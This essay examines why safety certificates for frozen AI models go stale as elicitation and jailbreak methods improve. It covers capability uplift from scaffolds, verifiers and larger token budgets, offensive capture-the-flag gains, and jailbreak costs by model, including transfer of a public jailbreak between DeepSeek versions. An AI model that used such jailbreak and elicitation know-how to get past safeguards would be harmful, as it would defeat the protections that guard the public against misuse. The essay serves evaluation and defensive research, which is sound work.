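# Keeping AI safety certificates current as elicitation and attack methods improve

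## What a safety certificate says about a model that does not change

A safety certificate for an AI model is a dated verdict that the model is safe enough for a stated use. It can be a formal certification, an audit, a government test, or the report a developer publishes with a new model. Regulators and buyers may rely on the verdict for months or years because the model has stayed the same. A model consists of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node in a neural network affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer normally freezes them when training ends, so users get the same weights that the testers had.

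*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, clearly states the common view of how long a safety report stays valid. A government institute tests a model and writes a report, and the developer releases the model. On this view, the report is valid because the released model is the one the institute tested, and it stays valid until the developer ships an update, when the institute tests again. The post is concerned with future models that keep learning from their users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which picks up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. CodeBot also refuses fewer and fewer requests, because users who argue with a refusal usually turn out to be harmless. After six months, the old report no longer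 describes the model in use. On the post's account, evaluations have a half-life only if the model keeps learning after it is tested.

The post is right about drift. A frozen model learns nothing from its conversations. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, the software has looked up stored text, and the weights have not changed. Nobody can wear down the model's refusals by arguing with it for six months, and a tester who repeats a test under the same conditions will get the same result, apart from random variation. But in the six months that CodeBot spends drifting, users, researchers and criminals find better ways to elicit a frozen model's capabilities and get around its restrictions. A frozen model's evaluation therefore also has a half-life, which depends on how fast those people improve.

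### What testers look for, and how

Developers test new models for a short list of dangerous abilities. The large developers' safety frameworks mostly cover helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Most frameworks set ability thresholds above which a model needs stronger protections. In 2025 several developers added such protections because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

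Testers often cannot try out the dangerous act itself, so they use stand-ins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bioweapon. It would be unethical to test whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. For cyberattacks, a common stand-in is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Other tests compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Outside bodies run some of this work, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little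 time.

How well a model does on any of these tests depends heavily on elicitation, the tester's work to get the model to show the most it can do. The simplest method is prompting, which means choosing the words of the request. A tester can also build a scaffold, software around the model that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, check its work and try again. Extra computation at the time of use lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts. In fine-tuning, the tester trains a copy of the model on examples of the task. This changes the copy's weights but leaves the original unchanged, and it shows what anyone who had the weights could do with them. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than a capable and motivated user could.

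Other tests concern safeguards, which stop a model from giving dangerous help it is able to give. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, and restrict who may use the model. An input that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are simple; researchers have got around refusal training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Developers employ red teams to attack the system and find jailbreaks before others do.

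### What a negative result depends on

Suppose that in March, five security specialists spend three weeks testing a new model. They write careful prompts, give the model a browser and a tool for running code, and let each attempt run to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, used the same limit for a 2026 set of cyber results. The model fails the hard challenges every time, and the developer certifies that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. The specialists have established only that one team, with the methods it knew and the budget it had, did not get a dangerous result by the end of March.

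A single clean success in a test of this kind proves that the model has the ability, but a failure, however often repeated, doesn't rule out that someone else would succeed with a method the team hasn't tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a limit of evaluations in general, which can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, makes the related point that a claim about a model's abilities is really about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those abilities.

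Scores can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more attention to this error, since models often do better in tests than in messy real work. A certifier cannot assume that the two errors cancel out, and a score that is too low is the more serious error for a safety verdict.

The March result depends on the model, the elicitation and attack methods, the attacker's budget and the setting of use. Freezing the weights keeps the model constant but not the other three. Outsiders may also struggle to confirm that the model is still the one tested, because companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

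*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to list the elicitation methods behind each evaluation, because identical models can perform very differently on the same task under different elicitation. Shah and colleagues cite a cyber benchmark on which researchers improved results up to twentyfold with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

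Compute budget works in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute describes a model's ability as a curve, with the score rising as the model gets more computation. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, the reported score is a lower bound. The institute and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens at the institute and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The institute found that results improved substantially for older models as well as newer ones, although the newer models made better use of the larger budget. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), a news item on the institute's July briefing, developers and policymakers who rely on lower-budget evaluations risk underestimating what models can do. So the certificate in the invented case offers some assurance against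 an attacker who uses 2.5 million tokens on each attempt, but much less against one who uses 50 million.

An attacker's resources also include skill, time and data. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept that limited elicitation may be enough when the threat is an unsophisticated attacker, but ask for a more thorough effort when the attacker is sophisticated. They note that even then, a state might have private fine-tuning data that no evaluator has.

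The setting of use covers the tools the model can use, the people who have access to it and the supervision over them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) supports the claim in its title with a blinded test in which the researchers kept each model fixed and varied the scaffolding, using 60 prompts per model and 180 in all. The test measured behavior, such as asking a user to clarify, so it bears only indirectly on dangerous abilities. The form of release matters more clearly, because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. For that reason, Goemans and colleagues think the safety argument for such a model may need more foresight.

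Certificates also become outdated for more ordinary reasons. The developer may alter the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters, any of which can change while a given model's weights stay the same. The users may change, as when a company opens a model to the public after certifying it for vetted staff. Test questions may leak. If they leaked before training ended, the model may have learned the answers, which would make the original score unreliable. If they leak later, a frozen model can reach them only through a search tool or a prompt, but that is enough to invalidate a re-test. Change logs, access records and new test questions address most of these problems.

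A frozen model can get a worse safety result even when the weights, the product and the users have stayed the same and the test questions are new, because someone has found a better elicitation or attack method. Keeping the model's certificate current means dealing with this kind of ageing. It is easy to miss because the new method appears in a preprint or on a forum, and the developer's own records contain no sign of it.

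### The inability claim and the safeguard claim

A developer can argue in two ways that a model is safe enough to release. In an inability claim, the developer argues that the model cannot do a dangerous task even with its safeguards removed. In a safeguard claim, the developer concedes that the model can do the task but relies on the safeguards to stop people from using that ability.

*Safety Cases* (2024), on which much later work builds, breaks the inability claim into steps. A red team works out how users could cause a disaster with an unrestricted model. It then designs proxy tasks that the model would have to manage first, and the model fails them even after fine-tuning. The model must also stay incapable even as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and the red team must be about as good as the users at finding dangerous strategies. A frozen model automatically meets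 the part about learning. The condition about the red team becomes harder to meet over time, because users keep looking for strategies after the red team has finished. In the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer divides the same claim into red lines and gives evidence that the system does not cross them. Where that evidence is a failed attempt to make the system cross a line, it reflects the methods used at the time, and better elicitation can overturn it.

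The safeguard claim becomes outdated as attacks improve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might support such a claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to harm. Red-team members try to get those requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests each member gets fulfilled against the hours they spend. The developer then estimates risk from those hours and from judgements about how long a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) would keep trying.

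In this scheme, the developer certifies how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and a new attack can suddenly reduce that effort. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which Clymer and colleagues define as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. An expert might need weeks to find a jailbreak that a novice could then copy in minutes. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, although for certain models the search now takes experts longer. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken as more adversaries appear, so in their scheme the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after release and follows black markets, social media and new jailbreak methods as attackers would.

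When a safeguard fails, a developer who hosts the model can often repair it without changing the model's weights, for instance by retraining a filter. A failed inability claim can't be repaired this way, because the ability was already in the weights when the model was tested. The developer has to make a safeguard claim instead, and may have to build the safeguards from nothing, because the inability claim was the reason for leaving them out. If the weights are public, safeguards mostly won't work either, since anyone who has the weights can easily remove many of them by fine-tuning. Better elicitation can also weaken a safeguard claim, because an answer that gets past the filters is more useful to an attacker who knows how to get good work out of the model.

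Shah and colleagues, setting out Google DeepMind's approach, warn that if a developer releases a model widely without much elicitation, someone may later discover a technique which shows that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. They aim to find the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of prompting, fine-tuning and extra computation. But there is always another way to raise the score, and they see "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They consider asking testers to put in more effort, weighted for quality, than the likely attacker would, but judge that this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the question open.

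Safeguard evaluations can give the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences or weaker defences to attack. This compensates for real attackers trying harder than the red team, and testing weaker defences also adds some safety margin. It helps less against later attackers, because even a red team that knows everything about the safeguards can use only the attacks known at the time.

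Goemans and colleagues offer a more practical stopping rule for elicitation. Ideally, evaluators continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. The set of known approaches changes from month to month, so they suggest that evaluators monitor public leaderboards, code repositories and preprints for new techniques. They concede that some people who find improvements have reasons not to share them.

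## Measuring how much more a frozen model can do with newer methods

A language model's weights determine how likely each token is to come next after a given text. The quality of the finished work also depends on the input text, how many times someone runs the model, and what they do with the output. How much newer methods can improve a frozen model's results depends on the technique and, even more, on the task.

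### How unchanged weights give better results

Prompts are the easiest thing to improve. A few solved examples at the top of a prompt show what kind of answer the user wants. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step. The intermediate results it generates become part of its input, so it can work through a long problem as a series of short ones.

Tools can make up for what a frozen model does badly and for information its weights don't contain. A calculator does exact arithmetic, and a search engine gives an old model access to papers published after its training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a GPT-4 system with web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short request for a substance, the system worked out a procedure and wrote the code for the robot.

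A scaffold can split a task across many runs of the model, giving sub-tasks to fresh copies and passing notes and error messages between them. One scaffold in the same review samples several possible next steps, scores them and explores the most promising. GPT-3.5 with this scaffold beat GPT-4 with plain prompting on a programming benchmark, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train. The scaffold used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

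Users can also make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to recognise the success. This is easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether they got in, but someone with 50 different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which one works. When there is no easy check, users can take the most common answer or train a second model, called a verifier, to grade the candidates.

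The same amount of computation can go into one long attempt, where the model can detect mistakes and start again. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces the older parts with a summary.

Light fine-tuning changes weights, but only in a copy of the model. One method trains a small model on explanations written by a stronger one. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a model with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) roughly matched ChatGPT after this training. They point out that the method can't improve the largest models, since it needs a better model as teacher. This limit is temporary for a certificate, because a model that was the best available when it passed its tests will have plenty of possible teachers two years later.

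Falling prices add to these gains even if attack methods don't improve. If the price of computation halves, an attacker who could afford 50 attempts can afford 100, and the chance of at least one success in the example above rises from 64% to 87%. If the price halves again, the chance rises to 98%. The price per attempt falls when chips get cheaper to rent or when better software runs the same weights more efficiently. A certificate that states its test budget only in dollars therefore becomes hard to interpret, while one that gives tokens or chip-hours lets a later reader work out what the same money would buy by then.

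### Expressing a gain in training computation

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different improvements. To compare techniques across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to improve results as much as the technique does. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and training a model to reach that score without it would take an estimated *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

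Their verifier example shows how to calculate the gain. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues gave school maths problems to two sizes of GPT-3, one with between 6 and 7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. They fine-tuned both on correct solutions, then had the smaller model write 100 candidate solutions to each problem and a verifier choose which one to submit. With the verifier, the smaller model outscored the larger one working without it. Both had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training computation was proportional to their size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. The smaller model still scored higher, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26.

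Making the verifier took little computation. Its training data came to about 150 million tokens (7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens a solution), which is 0.05% of 300 billion. But with the verifier, each answer took about 200 times as much computation as before.

When no model using the old method matches the score of a weaker model using the new one, the gain has to be estimated from a curve of score against training computation. In a 2023 experiment, a verifier that checked each step of a solution, not only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. With the old kind of verifier, using a model with 200 times the training computation raised it by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

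Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques of the time into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
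| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Tree search over possible steps | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifier | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Training on self-written, machine-checked coding puzzles | Over 22 on programming | About 0.04% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. These figures are dated, because they describe GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own. They took results from the papers that introduced the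 techniques, and the researchers who wrote those papers had reason to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with data from more recent models, they found a smaller gain.

The measure also has limits that matter more for certification than for forecasting. A gain of 26 on school maths doesn't make a model as good at everything as one with 26 times the training. The model in the table with a calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but it did not improve significantly at translation. A certifier also can't multiply the gains of several techniques, because Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. The ratio is meaningless for tasks that a bare model of any size cannot do. These include many of the dangerous tasks that testers care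 about, such as breaking into a network, which nobody can do without tools. For those tasks, the usable figure is the change in success rate.

### What eight GPU-hours bought an attacker

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured that change for an attacker with one open-weight model and very little money. The Princeton-led team gave the imaginary attacker no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from. The only help was the signal that a capture-the-flag challenge gives when the solver submits the right string. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model, inside an existing scaffold from New York University, and let the attacker vary five things:

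- the number of fresh attempts at each challenge;
- the number of rounds of commands and responses within an attempt;
- the prompt, which the model itself rewrote after reading the record of its last failure;
- the weights of a copy, which they fine-tuned on 33 of the model's own successful runs;
- the workflow of the scaffold, for which the model proposed new versions and tried them out on practice challenges.

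The challenges came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 taken from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 that no longer worked or that a text-only model couldn't attempt, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model solved 58% of the test challenges. The attacker then used an H100, a data-centre chip, for eight hours, at a rental cost of less than $36, and raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

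Rewriting the prompt after each failure helped most. The budget covered either up to 15 rounds of rewriting or 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds each. Fine-tuning worked with surprisingly little data, but more fine-tuning wasn't always better. After five passes over the 33 runs, the model did better on new challenges, but after ten passes its attempts were too similar for repeated tries to help much.

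Most of this gain depends on the attacker being able to start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that the attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. The attacker gets only one try at the second kind, and can improve it only by preparing beforehand or working longer during the try. Working longer stopped helping at 40 rounds, and fine-tuning took 7.1 of the eight hours.

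Part of the 40% gain comes from repetition alone, because the figure compares many attempts with a baseline of one, and repeated attempts would raise the score of any model that sometimes succeeds. Prompt rewriting beat plain repetition by a smaller margin, which is a better guide to what cleverer methods add. The result also rests on a single model and 36 fairly easy challenges. On the other hand, the attacker had no web browser, no human to review the failures and no advanced training methods, all of which real attackers could have. At the time, according to Wei and colleagues, the safety reports for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered repeated attempts (12 and 30, respectively) but none of the other four options.

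### Models that scored low and then high

A better-known jump is in the results of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new contests, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and select the most promising for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, which was the top score among models released before the contest, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*. The same model solved five of the six problems with the method from Huang and Yang (2025), *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

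The pipeline uses no tools or extra training. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. A second prompt turns the same model into a strict grader, which lists errors and gaps. The model corrects the solution and the grader checks it again, until it passes five checks in a row or the program stops without an accepted solution. This works partly because each new request gave the model a fresh thinking allowance. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens thinking about one request, too few for a typical Olympiad problem.

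Huang and Yang at first gave the model a hint for two of the problems, such as to try induction, but later got solutions without hints by using more computation. With the pipeline, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved five problems each, after scoring 21.4% and 38.1% under MathArena's protocol. An independent test by MathArena provides stronger support. It applied Huang and Yang's published code to a later contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd.

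Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had seen signs of this kind of hidden ability earlier in the year. No model did well on the 2025 US Olympiad at first, but a writer at Epoch AI thought that existing models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems, and that minor improvements would probably be enough.

The same thing happens in tests of hacking, a more dangerous skill than mathematics. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular raised token budgets to 10 to 50 times the usual, recent models solved some tasks for the first time. In AISI's own set of self-contained cyber tasks, models solved about 8% only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. According to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens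 but fell short on the sixth. Once the testers removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

Models also do better on longer attacks when they have a larger token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a company network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the token budget improved results by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which an attacker can do with more money and no new skill, improved results by up to 59%.

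### Where more effort adds little

The broadest comparison on fixed weights found much more mixed results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with one simple scaffold and far larger budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received automatic feedback on whether an answer was right.

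| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
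| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, testers already used large budgets, so there was less left to find. More surprisingly, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues warn against taking a flat result as the model's limit. When they split a fixed HealthBench budget over ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of successes rose from 50% to 78%, so one long attempt was a poor use of the computation.

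That gain is only useful to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is best. The same is true of the gains in the table, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model couldn't tell which. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. This gives certifiers a reason to expect larger gains from later methods in hacking, where the target's response shows whether an attempt worked, than in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

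Newer models may also leave less for outside software to add, because developers now train them to reason step by step and correct themselves, which early scaffolds had to make them do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, partly supports this. AISI used the software benchmark SWE-bench to compare the best available model in a minimal scaffold with the best model in the best scaffold anyone had built for it. The gap peaked in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and later narrowed. AISI doesn't know why. Scaffolds may matter less than they did, the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models.

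McFadyen and colleagues found a related pattern. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from spreading their budget over several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. But newer models generally kept improving for longer within a single attempt, while the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner. A certifier looking for further gains should therefore focus on longer single attempts for newer models and on multiple attempts for older ones.

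Some models seem to reach a limit. In the 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off well short of the end within a budget of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. But on their set of shorter hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Huang and Yang's pipeline also had a limit, failing on the sixth Olympiad problem with all three models.

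### The rate of gain per year

A re-certifier would like to know how much a frozen model gains in a year from better methods. This rate can be defined as the yearly growth in compute-equivalent gain. If the best methods on one date have a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a given model and set of tasks, and the best methods two years later have a gain of 20, the methods have improved fourfold, or twofold per year. Davidson and colleagues listed this rate as a question for future research and noted that the answer would help in designing safety buffers.

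The growth figures that AI testers quote most often measure progress from one model to the next, whereas a re-certifier needs to know how much newer methods improve the results of a single frozen model. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It compared successive models under the same 2.5-million-token cap and with the same simple scaffold to keep the results comparable over time. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview did improve between two tests, but the second test used a newer version of the model, so the improvement may not have come from better methods.

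The verifiers described earlier allow a rough estimate of how quickly newer methods improve what a frozen model can do. Cobbe and colleagues published their verifier in 2021, and an improved kind that checks every step followed in 2023. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the improvement was equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training computation, or a little under threefold per year. This estimate covers one technique, chosen because it worked, in one subject, and it depends on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation. It also leaves out the 800,000 human judgements about individual steps that the new verifier needed.

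The yearly gain from longer runs can also be estimated by multiplying the gain per tenfold increase in tokens by the number of tenfold increases a user can afford each year. On FrontierMath, a budget of 100,000 tokens was standard in 2024 and 1 million was common in 2025, and McFadyen and colleagues went to 10 million in 2026. The last of these increases added 11.7 points, which would put the gain at about 12 points a year. This estimate is even less reliable than the one for verifiers. The test had only 12 problems, the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and the two oldest models levelled off early. Budgets also grew partly because testers chose to spend more, whereas an attacker with a fixed amount of money can increase tokens only as fast as prices fall.

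Neither figure can be assumed to hold for a dangerous task. A re-certifier can get a more relevant figure by running the frozen model on the same unpublished tasks at intervals, each time with the best methods then known. The first comparison will probably overstate the rate of gain from new methods, because some of the gain will come from methods that existed at the time of certification but that the testers didn't use. For example, a well-run test in 2025 could have included everything Wei and colleagues' attacker needed.

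Even a well-measured average is little help in predicting when gains will come. Within weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from failing most of the Olympiad to solving most of it, because two researchers had written the right prompts. Anyone could then download their code.

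## Measuring how much easier a frozen model's safeguards have become to break

Once someone posts a jailbreak, anyone can copy it. A certifier who accepted a safeguard claim therefore needs to compare the effort an attack takes today with the effort it took when the certificate was issued. Testers usually express this effort as an attack success rate, hours of expert work, or money.

### Success rates, hours and dollars

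An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help from the model. It depends on the requests, the number of tries and the definition of success. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) used 50 requests and counted a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, while *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covered 7,826 requests. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that some researchers count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that are harmful or break the developer's policy. When it counted only complete answers to the original question, some attacks had much lower success rates than in the papers that introduced them.

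Success rates from different teams are therefore hard to compare. Even a single team's rate becomes outdated, because rerunning the same attacks on the same weights two years later will give about the same number, no matter how many better attacks people have invented since. The rate may even fall on a hosted model, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

AISI instead measures how long a skilled red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. The red-teamer can use any method known at the time of the test, so the result reflects the current state of attack methods. It also depends on who the red-teamers are. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". An old measurement can become useless as soon as someone publishes the jailbreak.

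FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on an automated search to find a reliable jailbreak. The estimate depends less on the skill of whoever runs the search, but it holds only for one toolkit at one set of prices. The cost falls when computation gets cheaper, and it can fall much further if someone adds a better attack to the toolkit.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

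AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and they drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The effort needed varied a great deal. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the older model took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

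The comparison is encouraging about new models, but it doesn't show how one model's safeguards hold up over time. AISI compared two different models, each with the defences it had when tested, and the 40-fold difference mostly reflects what developers had added in between. To measure how much easier one model becomes to break, AISI would have to retest the newer model a year later with the same safeguards and time the experts again. The older model's result is a hint that safeguards do weaken with time, since the expert was quick only because someone had already found the weakness and made it public. Before that, the model would presumably have taken longer to break.

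Davies attributes the improvement much more to developers' effort and investment than to models becoming more capable. AISI had data from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. A model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks (R² = 0.097). Extra training against attacks and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations made much more difference.

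Developers don't spend this effort evenly across kinds of misuse. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across providers, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A certificate based on the five-hour biological result is no evidence about safeguards against cyberattacks, so a re-certifier has to find out which kinds of request the developer worked to block. A general claim that the model is "robust" may have been wrong for most kinds of misuse when the certifier signed it.

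### Two models that held and two that broke

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) shows the same unevenness, measured in dollars. It tested four developers' models with the same attacks, built from 67 known techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

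The full test set had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, Timm and colleagues screened each combination on a few requests and ran only those that passed on the full set. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
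|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone cost $24, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated judges missed almost a quarter of the real successes when checked against human labels.

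The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound because the search found no successes in 1,000 random tries. A standard 95% confidence interval still allows for a success rate of up to about 0.4%, so several hundred thousand of the 100 million combinations could work. FAR.AI states in its post that the result is not a certificate of safety.

The dollar figures are also for an attacker who combines techniques at random. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Someone with the expert's experience would need only one or two tries on either model. The expert and the random search did best on the same models and domains, so a cheap automated search can at least show where a system is weak.

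Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which take more resources but can be especially effective against the most robust models. This omission matters most for the two models that withstood the attacks that were tested. In 2025, researchers showed that published defences with strong reported results failed against attacks designed specifically for them. A re-certifier can use the leaderboard to reject a system, but needs to run an adaptive attack before concluding that a system is still safe.

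### When an attack on one model works on its relatives

Developers often release a new version of a model while an older one stays in use. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, gives a reason not to treat each version's certificate separately. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test*, a post from May, that the model refused every harmful request when they asked directly. They then tried three jailbreaks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

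The quickest attack was also the most successful. Someone had shared the jailbreak on social media for V4-Pro's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes, with a success rate of 100%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

If someone breaks V3.2, the certificate for V4-Pro is therefore in doubt until a tester has tried the same attack on it, which in this case would have taken about 15 minutes. A jailbreak developed for a new model may well also work on a frozen older one, whose developer has moved on to other work.

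Weaknesses don't always carry over between models, however. Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5's predecessor. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on the older model and none on the newer one, but in the other four domains the newer model had about as many or more. A certifier who had looked only at biology would have concluded that the safeguards had improved in all five domains. A break in a related model is a good reason to test, but certifiers can't simply copy a break or a pass from one certificate to the next.

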